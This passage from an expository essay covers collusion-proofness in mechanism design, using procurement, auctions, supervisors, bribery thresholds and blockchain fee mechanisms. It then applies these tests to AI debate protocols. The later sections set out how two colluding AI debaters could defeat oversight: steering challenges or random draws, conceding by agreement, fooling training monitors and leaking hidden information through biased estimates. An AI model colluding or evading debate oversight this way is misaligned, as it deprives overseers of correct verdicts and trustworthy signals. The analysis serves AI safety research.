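Che and Kim therefore state a rank condition. For each agent i, let Πᵢ be a table with one row for each combination of his true type and his report, and one column for each combination of reports from all the agents. The entries are the probabilities of those combinations when everyone else is truthful. The method works if, for some pair of agents i and j,

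rank(Πᵢ and Πⱼ together) = rank(Πᵢ) + rank(Πⱼ) − 1,

where the rank is the number of rows that are not combinations of other rows. The two tables may share only the pattern of reports that appears when everyone is honest. A lie by one agent then leaves a different statistical trace from anything the other could report.

For two agents with two types each, the left side is generally 4 and the right side 7. Che and Kim use a result of Kosenok and Severinov to show that the condition holds generically (for almost all probability distributions) with four or more agents. It also holds generically with three agents if at least one has more than two types. In both cases the principal can achieve full extraction despite collusion, which she could not do with Laffont and Martimort's two agents.

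#### Collusion by a subgroup

A coalition that leaves some agents out can profit at their expense as well as the principal's. If the outsiders expect this, they may lie or stay away, and the principal loses her payoff after all.

Suppose a third supplier joins the procurement auction, so that the average price without collusion is 1/2. Che and Kim protect the buyer by singling out two members of the coalition, say suppliers 1 and 2, who jointly receive 1/2 minus whatever the buyer pays supplier 3. Supplier 3 still receives the next-lowest bid if he wins. Suppliers 1 and 2 owe 0.1 if supplier 3 wins at a price of 0.6, and 0.5 if they both bid 1 and he wins. The buyer always pays 1/2 in total, and supplier 3 has no reason to leave.

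The theorem covers every coalition that includes both of the chosen agents, however many others join, but not a coalition of supplier 3 with only one of them. It requires independent types and an outcome that is ex post implementable, which means each agent would still take part and tell the truth after learning everyone else's type. Che and Kim leave open whether a principal can stop a subgroup with correlated types from colluding, and at what cost.

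### Colluding over participation

In all these results, the agents join the mechanism before they collude. If the two suppliers can talk before they join, they will notice that they jointly lose money at a fixed price of 2/3 whenever both their costs exceed it, which happens one time in nine. Che and Kim acknowledge that the suppliers may then agree not to join, leaving the buyer without a supplier.

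The fixed fee in the seller's example fails in the same way. If both valuations are below 5/12, the buyers do better by staying out, so the seller's average revenue falls from 0.417 to 0.344. An ordinary second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2 would earn her 0.375 from colluding buyers, since it sells the item at that price three times out of four. The redesigned mechanism is safe from collusion that starts after the buyers have joined, but it earns less than the ordinary auction if they collude beforehand.

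Pavlov solves the problem by charging 5/9 only if the item sells. A lone bidder pays this price to the seller. If both buyers bid, the higher bidder gets the item and pays his bid to the loser, who pays the seller 5/9. Buyers bid if their valuations exceed 1/2, so again the item sells three times out of four and the seller's average revenue is 5/12.

The buyers would now maximize their total payoff by buying only when at least one valuation exceeds 5/9. But if they share the proceeds equally, a buyer with a valuation of 1 expects 0.360 from this scheme and 0.375 from refusing it, so he vetoes it. Pavlov proves that every other feasible scheme also makes some type of buyer worse off. The seller can recover her full revenue this way in some settings, but not all.

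*Weak Ex Ante Collusion and Design of Supervisory Institutions* (Mookherjee, Motta and Tsumagari, 2014) studies the same timing when only one colluder produces anything. The agent makes a good at a cost that only he knows. A supervisor receives a noisy signal of that cost, and the agent sees the signal too. The two can agree on a side contract before either responds to the principal's offer.

The collusion-proofness principle still holds in this setting if the colluders can coordinate on the equilibria of the side-contracting game that suit them. However, the principal can no longer always avoid a loss from collusion. Mookherjee and colleagues give conditions under which she loses something but still benefits from hiring the supervisor. They cite work by Motta showing that when the supervisor and agent collude only over their reports, she can often avoid any loss by having the agent choose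 from a menu of contracts before he can talk to the supervisor.

The principal would also do worse by delegating the whole contract to the supervisor than by having no supervisor, because he would add his own margin to the agent's information rent. Delegation works only if the agent can appeal to the principal. No one appeals in equilibrium, but the right to appeal raises the agent's expected payoff from refusing the side contract, which limits the supervisor's margin.

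### Coalitions that punish refusal

A colluder can also reduce what the other party gets by refusing to collude. In *Collusion as an Informed Principal Problem*, Quesada (2004) considers a principal who needs equal amounts of two inputs, each from a different supplier. Each supplier's unit cost is high or low, independently of the other's. One supplier, the proposer, makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to the other, the responder, and can commit to reporting a high cost if the responder refuses.

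In a made-up example, each supplier's unit cost is 1 or 2 with equal probability, and x units are worth 10x − x²/2 to the principal. Quesada's formulas for the best contract without collusion give 8 units if both costs are low, 6 if they differ and 4 if both are high. Under one set of payments, a high-cost supplier just covers his costs, while a low-cost supplier earns 6 if the other's cost is low and 4 if it is high. The principal's payoff averages 19. This contract is weakly collusion-proof if the proposer cannot make threats.

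With the threat, a low-cost responder who refuses can expect only 4 instead of an average of 5. The proposer can therefore offer the following side contract. If the proposer's cost is low and the responder's is high, both report high costs. If both costs are low, they report truthfully and the responder pays the proposer 2. In all other cases they report truthfully and pay each other nothing.

A low-cost responder gets 4 under this contract whatever the proposer's cost. He would also get 4 by refusing, or by accepting and claiming a high cost, so he accepts and tells the truth. A low-cost proposer gains 2 when both costs are low and loses nothing when they differ, because producing 4 units at the high-cost payment also earns him 4. The principal's average payoff falls from 19 to 18.

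The side contract leaves the suppliers' total payoff unchanged for every pair of costs. It moves money from the responder to the proposer, and the principal's loss is a by-product. A test that checks only for a gain in the total would not detect the side contract.

Quesada shows that the principal can defeat this threat by changing the proposer's payments.

| Proposer's cost | Responder's cost | Units | Proposer's profit before the change | Proposer's profit after the change |
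|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Low | High | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| High | Low | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| High | High | 4 | 0 | −1 |

If a low-cost proposer now has both suppliers report high costs when the responder's cost is high, he earns 3 instead of 5. This loss of 2 is as likely as the gain of 2 when both costs are low, so he gains nothing on average from the scheme. The change does not affect the proposer's average profits or the principal's payoff.

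But the remedy requires the proposer to accept a loss of 1 when both costs are high. If the suppliers can compare costs before joining, they will refuse together in that case. Quesada proves that, in this model, threats and joint participation decisions harm the principal only when combined. In the example, the best contract she can then offer calls for 5 units whenever the responder's cost is high, 6 if only the proposer's is high and 8 if both are low, which gives her an average payoff of 18.75.

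An uninformed third party who wanted to maximize the suppliers' total payoff would not harm the principal, even with the same threats and timing. Laffont and Martimort's side-contract designer is therefore not always the most dangerous opponent, because a coalition that serves one member can hurt the principal more.

The threat has to be credible. In the example it is, because a low-cost proposer earns the same on average from either report and so loses nothing by carrying it out. If he did stand to lose something, Quesada suggests that he could hand over a deposit, to be returned only if the responder accepts or the proposer carries out the punishment. The principal cannot undo the threat by rewarding a responder who says he has refused, because a responder who had accepted would say the same.

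Results differ in other settings. Mookherjee and colleagues cite two auction models in which coalitions punish refusal and collude over participation. Such coalitions leave the seller worse off in Dequiedt's 2007 model, which has two possible valuations, but not in Che and Kim's 2009 model, which has a continuous range of valuations. Quesada, however, expects her own result to carry over to continuous costs.

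### Extortion of a supervisor or an agent

Mookherjee and Tsumagari (2022), in *Regulatory Mechanism Design with Extortionary Collusion*, add threats to the model with a supervisor. The side contract also specifies what each party will report if the other refuses it. They assume that both parties can commit to these threats, for instance because the parties deal with each other repeatedly and have reputations to protect.

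The collusion-proofness principle still holds, but the direct mechanism needs an extra message. The principal's original mechanism may let the supervisor send a report that guarantees him a minimum payoff whatever the agent says. If he never sends that report in equilibrium, the usual direct mechanism omits it, which exposes him to worse threats. Mookherjee and Tsumagari therefore add a message that gives him the same guarantee.

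The result that bargaining power within the coalition makes no difference to the principal no longer holds when the parties can threaten each other. Without threats, both parties sign a side contract only if neither loses by it, so the principal only has to remove their joint gains. Threats let the stronger party take money from the weaker one.

If the agent has at least as much bargaining power as the supervisor, hiring the supervisor is worthless to the principal. The agent knows everything the supervisor knows, so the agent can hold the supervisor to a fixed payoff and have the supervisor confirm whatever report suits the agent best. If the supervisor has more bargaining power, collusion is less efficient because the supervisor does not know the agent's cost.

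Mookherjee and Tsumagari give a sufficient condition for such a supervisor to be worth hiring when the principal is buying a single indivisible good. His value to the principal falls to zero as the agent's bargaining power approaches his own. In this setting, the principal always does worse than she would if the colluders could not make threats.

Mookherjee and Tsumagari relate the result to two policy changes. In an experiment in India that Duflo and colleagues reported in 2013, some firms received randomly assigned pollution auditors instead of choosing their own. The auditors then reported more pollution, and actual pollution fell. Vanutelli found in 2020 that towns in Italy collected more property tax and ran larger budget surpluses after random assignment replaced the mayors' choice of auditors. Mookherjee and Tsumagari argue that models without extortion cannot explain these effects,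 because bargaining power does not matter in those models. The outcomes fit their explanation but do not show that anyone had threatened an auditor.

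## Measuring how much collusion a mechanism resists

A mechanism that fails the tests for collusion-proofness may still discourage collusion. Its defender can make this claim checkable by stating how large an outside stake must be to make collusion worthwhile, how many agents may collude, and how much of a secret payment reaches its recipient.

### The collusion threshold

Colluders who corrupt a decision usually earn less from the mechanism than honest agents would. Let L be the total payment they give up, p the amount by which they raise the probability of a false decision, and S their outside stake. If they can compensate one another freely, a plan pays when

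pS > L,

which means that S has to exceed L/p. The collusion threshold is the lowest value of L/p among all the plans open to the coalition.

In a made-up example, a coalition can choose between two plans. The first costs 30 in lost payments and raises the probability of a false decision by 0.5, so it is profitable only if the stake exceeds 60. The second costs 45 but raises the probability by 0.9, so it is profitable only if the stake exceeds 50. The more expensive plan therefore sets the threshold, at 50.

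If some plan raises the probability of a false decision without lowering the coalition's payoff, the threshold is zero and the mechanism is not collusion-resistant. The mechanism may still satisfy every coalition incentive constraint, because a group that gains nothing by colluding does not violate them. But any outside stake in the false decision, however small, gives such a group a reason to collude.

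### When a bribe works

The calculation changes if colluders lose part of each payment on the way. Suppose a bribe that costs the briber b is worth only kb to the recipient, where k is a number between 0 and 1. The briber gains G if the recipient cooperates, and the recipient loses L by cooperating. The briber will pay anything less than G, and the recipient will accept anything worth more than L to him. A bribe that suits both exists exactly when

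kG > L.

If the bribe is certain to change the decision and the briber has no other costs, G equals the outside stake and the threshold is L/k.

The standard setting for this calculation is Jean Tirole's 1986 model, in which an agent can bribe a supervisor to keep quiet. The supervisor sometimes finds proof of something the agent would rather hide, such as the agent's low costs. The supervisor can suppress proof but cannot forge it.

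Suppose the agent loses 100 if the supervisor reports him, and k is 0.6. The agent will pay a bribe of at most 100, which is worth 60 to the supervisor, so the principal has to pay the supervisor at least 60 for a report. If she paid only 50, the agent could offer a bribe of 90, which is worth 54 to the supervisor. The supervisor would keep quiet, and the agent would be better off by 10.

In Tirole's original model, a bribe reaches the supervisor in full, so k is 1 and the reward has to be 100. The cost to the principal depends on the supervisor's attitude to risk, because he signs his contract before he knows what he will find. Suppose he finds proof one time in four. The principal can pay 100 for a report and deduct 25 from his wage in every case, so he breaks even on average. A risk-neutral supervisor accepts these terms, and the threat of collusion costs the principal nothing. But a supervisor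 who refuses any risk of a loss has to receive the full 100 on top of his wage. If a report saves the principal exactly what it costs the agent, she then gains nothing from hiring the supervisor.

*The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) builds on this model and adds the loss in transit. Congress is the principal, a regulated firm is the agent, and a regulatory agency is the supervisor. A benefit worth one dollar to the agency costs the firm 1 + λ dollars, so k is 1/(1 + λ). A k of 0.6 corresponds to a λ of about 0.67.

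Laffont and Tirole give several reasons for the loss. A cash bribe exposes both sides to legal sanctions, officials would prefer money to entertainment of the same value, and serving one interest may conflict with an agency's concern for public service. They consider cash bribes uncommon, and the hope of a later job with the firm more widespread. A firm can also reward an agency by not criticising it in public.

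The principal can also reduce the stake. If she changes the agent's contract so that a report costs him 50 instead of 100, a reward of 30 is enough. Laffont and Tirole find that Congress does best to reduce the stake by giving the firm weaker incentives to cut costs, so the firm gains less from the agency's silence.

### Why a threshold needs a coalition size and a payment technology

If colluders lose 40 per cent of every bribe, a reward of 60 gives a threshold of 100. A fixed loss of 40 per deal gives the same threshold. But if the principal raises the reward to 300, the threshold becomes 500 with the percentage loss and only 340 with the fixed loss. Laffont and Tirole mention a variant with fixed costs, in which a group of bribers spends a set amount per member on collecting the money. A large group with little at stake per head may then be unable to pay any bribe.

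The fraction k may also change with the stake. *A theory of supervision with endogenous transaction costs* (Faure-Grimaud, Laffont and Martimort) derives the cost of collusion from the supervisor's aversion to risk instead of assuming it. In the paper's model, this cost depends on the size of the stake and the accuracy of the supervisor's information. An estimate of k from small bribes may therefore be wrong for large ones.

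Coalition size also matters, because agents can pool their money to bribe the supervisor. If the same proof would expose two agents who each stand to lose 100, together they can deliver a bribe of 120. A reward of 60 then protects the principal only if each agent has no more than 50 at stake.

Without these details, no observation could refute a claim of resistance. If an agent bribed the supervisor, the principal's adviser could always reply that the stake was unusually large, that a second agent had contributed, or that the colluders had found a way to pay that lost little of the bribe. But one counterexample would refute the claim that a single agent who loses 40 per cent of every bribe will not bribe the supervisor for a stake of 100 or less.

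### Other definitions of resistance to coalitions

Game theorists and computer scientists have defined resistance to coalitions in several other ways. The differences are easiest to see in the case of the supervisor. If he keeps quiet, he loses his reward and the agent gains 100.

Robert Aumann defined strong equilibrium in 1959. In a strong equilibrium, no coalition of any size can make all its members better off by changing their strategies while everyone else's stay the same. The supervisor gains nothing by keeping quiet unless the agent pays him, so even a reward of zero for reporting meets this standard.

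A coalition-proof Nash equilibrium, which Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston introduced in 1987, only has to withstand agreements that are self-enforcing. For example, two suppliers compete for a job that goes to the lower bidder at his own price, and both know that each has a cost of 0.4. In equilibrium both bid 0.4 and earn nothing. If they agreed to bid 1 each and toss a coin for the job, each would expect to earn 0.3, so the equilibrium is not strong. But either supplier could then earn 0.59 by bidding 0.99 instead. The agreement is therefore not self-enforcing, and the equilibrium is coalition-proof. Colluders who can enforce a side contract, as in Laffont and Martimort's model, can prevent this undercutting.

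Abraham, Dolev, Gonen and Halpern introduced the k-resilient equilibrium in 2006. Here k is the maximum coalition size and is unrelated to bribes. The strong form of the definition rules out any deviation by such a coalition that benefits even one member, while a weaker form rules out only those that benefit every member. No reward can satisfy the strong form in the supervisor's case, because the agent always gains from the supervisor's silence, however much the supervisor loses by it.

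Any positive reward is enough for group strategyproofness, because the supervisor then loses something by keeping quiet. Goldberg and Hartline (2004) propose a stronger standard, t-truthfulness, in *Collusion-Resistant Mechanisms for Single-Parameter Agents*. This standard applies to the coalition's total payoff, so the supervisor's reward must be at least 100.

Blockchain researchers use a similar standard for auctions in which users bid to have their transactions recorded. *Barriers to Collusion-resistant Transaction Fee Mechanisms* (2024) calls an auction c-side-contract-proof if the miner, who assembles the record, and up to c users cannot increase their total payoff by jointly departing from the rules. If the supervisor took the miner's place, he would again need a reward of 100.

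| Definition | Coalitions covered | Side payments | What colluders know | Reward the supervisor needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong equilibrium | Any size | None | Everyone's payoffs | 0 |
| Coalition-proof Nash equilibrium | Any size, if the agreement enforces itself | None | Everyone's payoffs | 0 |
| k-resilience, weak form | Up to k agents | None | Everyone's payoffs | 0 |
| Group strategyproofness | Any size | None | Each other's valuations | Anything above 0 |
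| Bribe inequality with k = 0.6 | One briber and one recipient | 40 per cent lost | What the supervisor found | 60 |
| t-truthfulness | Up to t agents | Unlimited | Each other's valuations and all other bids | 100 |
| c-side-contract-proofness | The miner and up to c users | Unlimited | All bids | 100 |
| k-resilience, strong form | Up to k agents | Unnecessary, since no member may gain | Everyone's payoffs | No reward is enough |

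Group strategyproofness roughly corresponds to k = 0 in the bribe inequality, and t-truthfulness to k = 1. Weak collusion-proofness can depend on colluders hiding information from each other, but the definitions in the table do not.

### How little group strategyproofness may cost a briber

Goldberg and Hartline illustrate the weakness of group strategyproofness with a hundred people who can share the $100 cost of producing a digital good. The rule finds the largest group whose members are all willing to pay an equal share of the cost, and only they receive the good. One person values it at $0.99, ninety-eight value it at $1, and the last values it at $100.

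If everyone bids honestly, the first person will not pay a $1 share of the cost, and a smaller group would have to pay more than $1 each. So the last person pays the whole $100 and gains nothing. If the first person bids $1 instead, all hundred people receive the good for $1 each. The first person loses one cent, and the last person gains $99.

The rule is group strategyproof because someone in the coalition loses. But by the bribe inequality, the last person can compensate the first if k is greater than 0.01/99, or about one part in 10,000, a threshold that almost any means of payment would meet.

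A random draw can take the place of a side payment. Goldberg and Hartline describe an auction in which the first bidder can buy an item for 10. The second bidder's price is also 10 if the first bids at least 10, and 1 otherwise. A second auction has the same rules with the bidders' roles reversed. Each auction is group strategyproof, because a bidder can help the other only by giving up a profitable purchase.

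Now suppose the seller tosses a coin to decide which auction to run, and both bidders value an item at 11. If they bid honestly, each buys at 10 and earns 1. If both bid 2, one gets an item for 1 and earns 10 while the other gets nothing, so each expects to earn 5. Both expect to gain without paying each other. Colluders who meet repeatedly could get the same average gain by taking turns.

### Complete protection against small coalitions

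Although Goldberg and Hartline call their mechanisms "collusion-resistant", t-truthfulness is a full guarantee against collusion by coalitions within the size limit, not a measure of how much collusion would cost.

They prove that for coalitions of two or more, only posted prices give this guarantee. The seller has to set each buyer's price before seeing any bids, and the buyer can only accept or refuse it. The result also covers lotteries over such prices. It follows that a mechanism safe from every pair is safe from coalitions of every size.

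The proof compares what one bidder loses by lying with what another could gain from the lie.

1. Suppose bidder i's true value is v and he bids w instead. His expected loss is at most (w − v) times the resulting change in his probability of winning.

2. Bidder j must not gain more from the lie than bidder i loses, since otherwise the two could share the difference.

3. This has to hold for every true value that bidder i might have. The change from v to w can therefore be split into n equal steps, with the bid at the start of each step treated as his true value.

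4. Adding up the steps limits bidder j's total gain to (w − v) times the change in bidder i's probability of winning, divided by n. If the bid rises from 0 to 1 and the probability also rises from 0 to 1, the limit is 1 with one step, 0.1 with ten and 0.001 with a thousand.

5. Since n can be as large as one likes, bidder j gains nothing. The same argument in reverse shows that he loses nothing either, so one bidder's bid cannot affect another's prospects.

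Posting prices can lose a seller much of her potential revenue if she does not know what buyers will pay. Goldberg and Hartline compare her revenue with what she would have earned from the best single price if she had known every valuation. If valuations lie between 1 and h, any posted-price rule can earn as little as 1/ln h of that amount. For valuations between 1 and 100, this is about 22 per cent.

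To avoid this loss, Goldberg and Hartline accept a small probability that the protection fails. Their auction counts how many bidders would pay each of several candidate prices. It then rounds each count down to the nearest point on a randomly placed grid and chooses the price that would earn the most with the rounded counts. A coalition of t bidders can change a count by at most t, which doesn't affect the rounded count unless a grid point lies within that distance.

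Suppose each grid point is twice the one before, and 1,000 bidders would pay a certain price. The probability that a grid point lies close enough to 1,000 for colluders to move the count across it is about 3 per cent for ten colluders and 29 per cent for a hundred. The protection weakens gradually as the coalition grows, and it limits how often a coalition can gain but not how much.

Even complete protection of this kind can leave the collusion threshold close to zero. A buyer who values an item at 10.01 and faces a posted price of 10 loses only 0.01 by not buying, so someone outside the auction who wants the item to remain unsold can persuade him with any bribe above 0.01.

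### Side contracts in blockchain auctions

A blockchain is a shared record of transactions, and users bid for the limited space in each new block. The miner who assembles the block can leave out bids or add fake ones, so the party running the auction may also collude.

Chung and Shi began the work on side-contract-proofness with *Foundations of Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2021). A step in one of the paper's proofs shows why the number of colluding users matters. In a made-up example of that step, the miner can add a fake bid of zero that reduces two users' fees by 1 each. This reduces his own revenue by only 1 because he receives only part of the fees. He and one user would break even by colluding, but he and both users would gain 1 in total.

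The result of such a test also depends on what the coalition's payoff is compared with. According to *Barriers to Collusion-resistant Transaction Fee Mechanisms*, side-contract-proofness compares the colluders' total payoff with what the same people would have earned honestly. Roughgarden's earlier condition, OCA-proofness, compares it with the honest payoff of the miner and the users who should have won. Suppose the miner and a losing user would together earn 4 honestly and 7 by colluding, while the miner and the rightful winners would together have earned 10 honestly. The collusion violates side-contract-proofness but not OCA-proofness, because 7 is more than 4 but less than 10.

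*Maximizing Miner Revenue in Transaction Fee Mechanism Design* (2023) uses a graded version of collusion resistance that allows a coalition to gain up to a stated amount ε. The definition also sets a minimum number of honest users and upper limits on the share of miners who collude, the number of users who collude, and the number of bids the coalition controls. Suppose the colluding miners receive 30 per cent of total revenue, and a colluding user raises that revenue by 10 by overbidding. The miners gain 3, so the user must lose at least 3 − ε to keep the coalition's total gain within ε.

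An auction with a small ε does not necessarily have a positive collusion threshold. The number ε limits what colluders can gain from the auction itself, but a positive threshold requires that they lose by colluding. If they can gain even a little, they may collude without any outside stake.

Even when bidders can gain nothing, an auction may still let them harm others for free. Suppose the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, and two bidders value the item at 10 and 9. The second bidder will lose anyway, so he can bid 9.99 and raise the winner's price by almost 1.

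*Beyond Incentive Compatibility* (2026) proves that in an auction with two winners, a miner and one user can never increase their total payoff by colluding. But if the two users' valuations are 1 and 2, the miner and the first user can harm the second without losing anything themselves. The auction is therefore side-contract-proof for coalitions with one user, but any outside stake in harming the second user would make collusion worthwhile.

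The same paper therefore proposes a separate condition, which an auction fails if a coalition can harm others without harming itself. Neither condition implies the other. For example, one posted-price auction satisfies the new condition for coalitions with any number of users but is not side-contract-proof even for coalitions with only one. The new condition comes closer to a positive threshold, because colluders can't harm others without some loss to themselves. Calculating the threshold would still require knowing the smallest possible loss.

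## Applying the tests to two informed debaters

A debate protocol must first withstand one dishonest debater acting alone. A protocol that fails this test violates an individual incentive constraint, and there is little point in asking what two debaters could do together. The main theoretical proposals pass the test under stated conditions.

### Guarantees against one dishonest debater

The original guarantee, proved by Irving and colleagues, is that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a judge so that optimal play in the debate gives the right answer. PSPACE contains the problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question, however long it takes. The judge needs only polynomial time, the usual standard for a feasible computation.

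One example of a debate is counting the primes up to some large number. The first debater, Alice, states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. The second debater, Bob, picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice splits it again. The dispute soon narrows to a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

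Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, define the standard more generally. In their model, both debaters see the true state of the world and their payoffs add up to zero. A debate is truth-promoting if every Nash equilibrium leads to an accurate answer. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only its own strategy, so the definition covers only deviations by one debater at a time.

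Later protocols drop the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives an honest-debater guarantee, under which a debater defending the truth wins with at least a stated probability whatever its opponent does. The honest debater needs only polynomial time, even if its opponent has unlimited computing power, and the judge answers only a fixed number of questions. But the guarantee applies only if the debaters can write out a complete argument that a human could in principle check.

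In a long argument, a dishonest debater can also split an easy question into parts so hard that neither debater can find the flaw, although both know there is one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by giving the debaters different jobs. A prover splits the claim into subclaims, an estimator assigns them probabilities, and the prover earns points by showing whether a probability is too high or too low.

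An honest prover does well against any estimator if it can solve the subclaims and its argument is stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims rarely overturn the conclusion. The guarantee against a dishonest prover is weaker. For each strategy the prover might use, some estimator keeps the prover's average payoff low, but the right estimator depends on the strategy. Truthful answers are therefore a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. The 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint.

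*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger result for the same class of problems. In its protocol, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best for each debater whatever the other does. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob can win at once by showing that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims. Otherwise he draws one subclaim at random, and the debate continues on that subclaim until a human can judge it.

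If Alice's original claim is false, she loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, where ρ is the greatest sensitivity the rules allow and d is the number of levels. The principal can repeat the debate until the chance of missing the error is small.

In each of these results, one debater plays honestly or to win, while the other may use any strategy. None of the results covers two debaters who depart from the rules together.

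### How a pair defeats the same protocols

Each protocol relies on the opponent to do something about a false claim, and a colluding opponent can simply do something else.

| Protocol | What an honest opponent does | What a colluding opponent does |
|---|---|---|
| Original debate (prime counting) | Picks the half with the wrong count | Picks a half with the right count |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Objects to a wrong step | Never objects |
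| Prover-estimator debate | Gives the false claim a low probability | Gives it a high probability |
| Li and colleagues' protocol | Draws a subclaim at random | Chooses a true subclaim |

There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose Alice claims there are 26, with 15 in the lower half (correct) and 11 in the upper half (one too many). If Bob challenges the lower half, every count she gives from then on can be true. The judge finally checks one number, finds that Alice described it correctly, and rules in her favour.

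Repeating the debate does not protect against collusion. In an example adapted from Li and colleagues, Alice says that 66 of 99 published papers support a claim that needs a majority to be true. Only 49 of those 66 support it, and none of the other 33 does, so the claim is false. An honest Bob who draws one of the 66 at random picks one of the 17 that don't support the claim about 26 per cent of the time, so over 12 debates he has a 97 per cent chance of exposing Alice at least once. A colluding Bob picks one of the 49 supporting papers every time, so Alice wins all 12 debates.

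Colluders can even produce a false verdict without making a false statement. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates the version of doubly-efficient debate for uncertain judgments. At each step, one debater estimates the probability that the next entry in a computation is 1. To settle the entry, each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1. The protocol adds the two numbers and keeps only the fractional part of the sum. The entry is 1 if the result does not exceed the estimate.

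The result is random if at least one debater honestly picks its number at random. But if the accurate estimate is 0.1 and colluding debaters supply 0.02 and 0.03, the result is 0.05, which is below 0.1, so the improbable entry is accepted. They can steer the whole computation this way while keeping every estimate accurate.

In prover-estimator debate, collusion can also mislead a principal who monitors training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose using the prover's average payoff to judge whether training has worked. This payoff should reach 1/ρ^(d+1) if the prover is honest. An estimator that agrees with every answer, true or false, gives the prover exactly that amount if the prover accepts all the later estimates.

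### Why a constant-sum debate is weakly collusion-proof

These protocols can still meet Laffont and Martimort's weaker standard. A debate is weakly collusion-proof if the payments to the two debaters add up to C whatever they say and whatever the judge decides, the debaters value only those payments, and truthful play is an equilibrium. In the earlier numerical example, where the rules assign one debater the false side, "truthful" play means that each debater argues to win.

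1. Take any side contract. It can change what the debaters say and therefore who wins, but the protocol still pays them C in total. The side payments cancel out, so the pair's payoff is C.

2. The empty side contract also gives the pair C. The side-contract designer, who wants the largest total, can't do better, so the empty contract is a best choice.

3. A debater who refuses the empty contract takes part in the same debate. If the refusal changes no one's beliefs, its payoff is the same as if it had accepted, so it is willing to accept.

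4. Truthful play is an equilibrium by assumption, which completes the definition.

The proof holds whatever the debaters know about each other or the question, but it assumes they have no other costs. If preparing an argument costs each debater 0.5, an honest debate with a prize of 10 leaves them with 9 in total. If they agree in advance that one will concede, they can both skip the preparation and keep the full 10 between them. The payments are still constant-sum, but the payoffs are not, and the empty side contract is no longer a best choice.

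### Equally good side contracts and false verdicts

Weak collusion-proofness requires only that the empty side contract be one of the best. In the example, an honest debate for the prize of 10 brings the true side 8 on average and the false side 2. The debaters could instead agree that the true side will concede and the false side will pay it 8. The false side then wins 10 and keeps 2, so each side gets the same as its average from an honest debate, but the verdict is always false.

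They could just as well agree that the false side will concede in return for 2. The debaters are indifferent between the two agreements and an honest debate, but the principal is not, because the verdict is never correct under the first agreement, always correct under the second, and correct four times out of five in an honest debate.

The debate is not robustly collusion-proof, because these agreements change the principal's expected payoff. If a correct verdict is worth 100 to her and a false one nothing, the first agreement reduces her expected payoff from 80 to 0. The debate is not strongly collusion-proof either, because in another equilibrium the designer offers that agreement instead of the empty contract.

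### Adding an outside stake

Now suppose the false side receives b from outside the debate if the verdict is false. An honest debate gives the pair 10 + 0.2b on average, because the verdict is false one time in five. If the true side concedes, the pair gets 10 + b. Colluding therefore gains them 0.8b, which is positive for any b above zero.

In the earlier notation, the two debaters together give up no payments by colluding (L = 0) and raise the probability of a false verdict by p = 0.8, so the collusion threshold L/p is zero. With a stake of 1, the debater on the true side will concede for any payment above 8, and the debater on the false side will pay up to 8.8.

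If the debaters cannot compensate each other, the false side's stake has no influence on the true side, so a true-side debater concedes only if its personal stake in a false verdict is large enough. By conceding, it gives up an expected payment of 8 and raises the probability of a false verdict by 0.8, so its stake has to exceed 8/0.8 = 10. This threshold always equals the prize of 10, because a debater that would have won with probability q gives up 10q and raises the probability of a false verdict by q.

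This higher threshold applies to a single debate in which the sides are already fixed. Suppose the same two debaters meet twice and swap sides. If they debate honestly, each expects 8 + 2 = 10 over the two debates. If each concedes when it has the true side, each still gets 0 + 10 = 10 without any payment between them, but both verdicts are false. If both have even a small stake in false verdicts, they gain by taking turns conceding.

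An agreement made before a coin toss assigns the sides has the same effect, since each debater expects 5 with or without it. But in both cases, the debater that has to concede could gain by breaking the agreement if its stake is below 10, so the agreement needs to be enforced somehow.

Some protocols put less at risk than the example. In prover-estimator debate with ρ = 4 and d = 3, an informed estimator that endorses a false answer loses 1/256 compared with exposing it, if the prover then accepts its estimates, although the final round can change the payoffs by up to 1. An estimator with a personal stake of 0.004 in having the false answer rewarded would therefore have enough reason to endorse it, even without compensation.

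A debater can have an outside stake in something other than a false verdict. Holland and colleagues write a debater's payoff as its success in the debate plus a latent objective weighted by λ. Their debater's latent objective is to reveal information about an unrelated question, which it does by slightly biasing its estimates. In their model, small biases do not affect who wins, but the information they convey adds up from round to round.

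A debater can do this without a partner, and the collusion threshold does not detect it because the verdict remains correct. A colluding opponent would make it even easier by not objecting to larger biases.

### What shared knowledge does for the colluders

In Laffont and Martimort's model, the principal can sometimes exploit what colluders hide from each other. She cannot do this with two debaters who both know the right answer. They can agree that the debater on the true side will concede, and neither can pretend to the other that it has the false side.

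The false side may still keep the size of its stake private, but this does little to prevent collusion. The true side loses 8 by conceding, whatever the false side's stake is, so a fixed payment of 8.10 is enough to persuade it. The false side gains from making this payment if its stake exceeds 0.125.

Hidden information about the strength of the evidence is a greater obstacle. Suppose only the true side knows whether its chance of winning is 0.95 or 0.65, and the two cases are equally likely. It then requires 9.5 to concede in the first case and 6.5 in the second. If the false side offers 9.5, the true side accepts in both cases but receives 3 more than it needed in the second, and the offer is worthwhile only if the stake exceeds 1.875. If the false side offers 6.5, the true side accepts only in the second case, but any positive stake makes the offer worthwhile. Hidden information therefore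 reduces the number of debates the pair can corrupt, but the threshold for the stake remains zero.

Debate designs tend to remove even this obstacle. In Kovařík and Carey's basic model, both debaters see the true state of the world, although they mention partial observation as an extension. Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's activations, the internal signals of its neural network, from earlier steps. They expect this to make intentional lies trivial to discover, but it would also let colluders check whether a partner intends to keep their agreement.

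### When no verdict rule can track the truth

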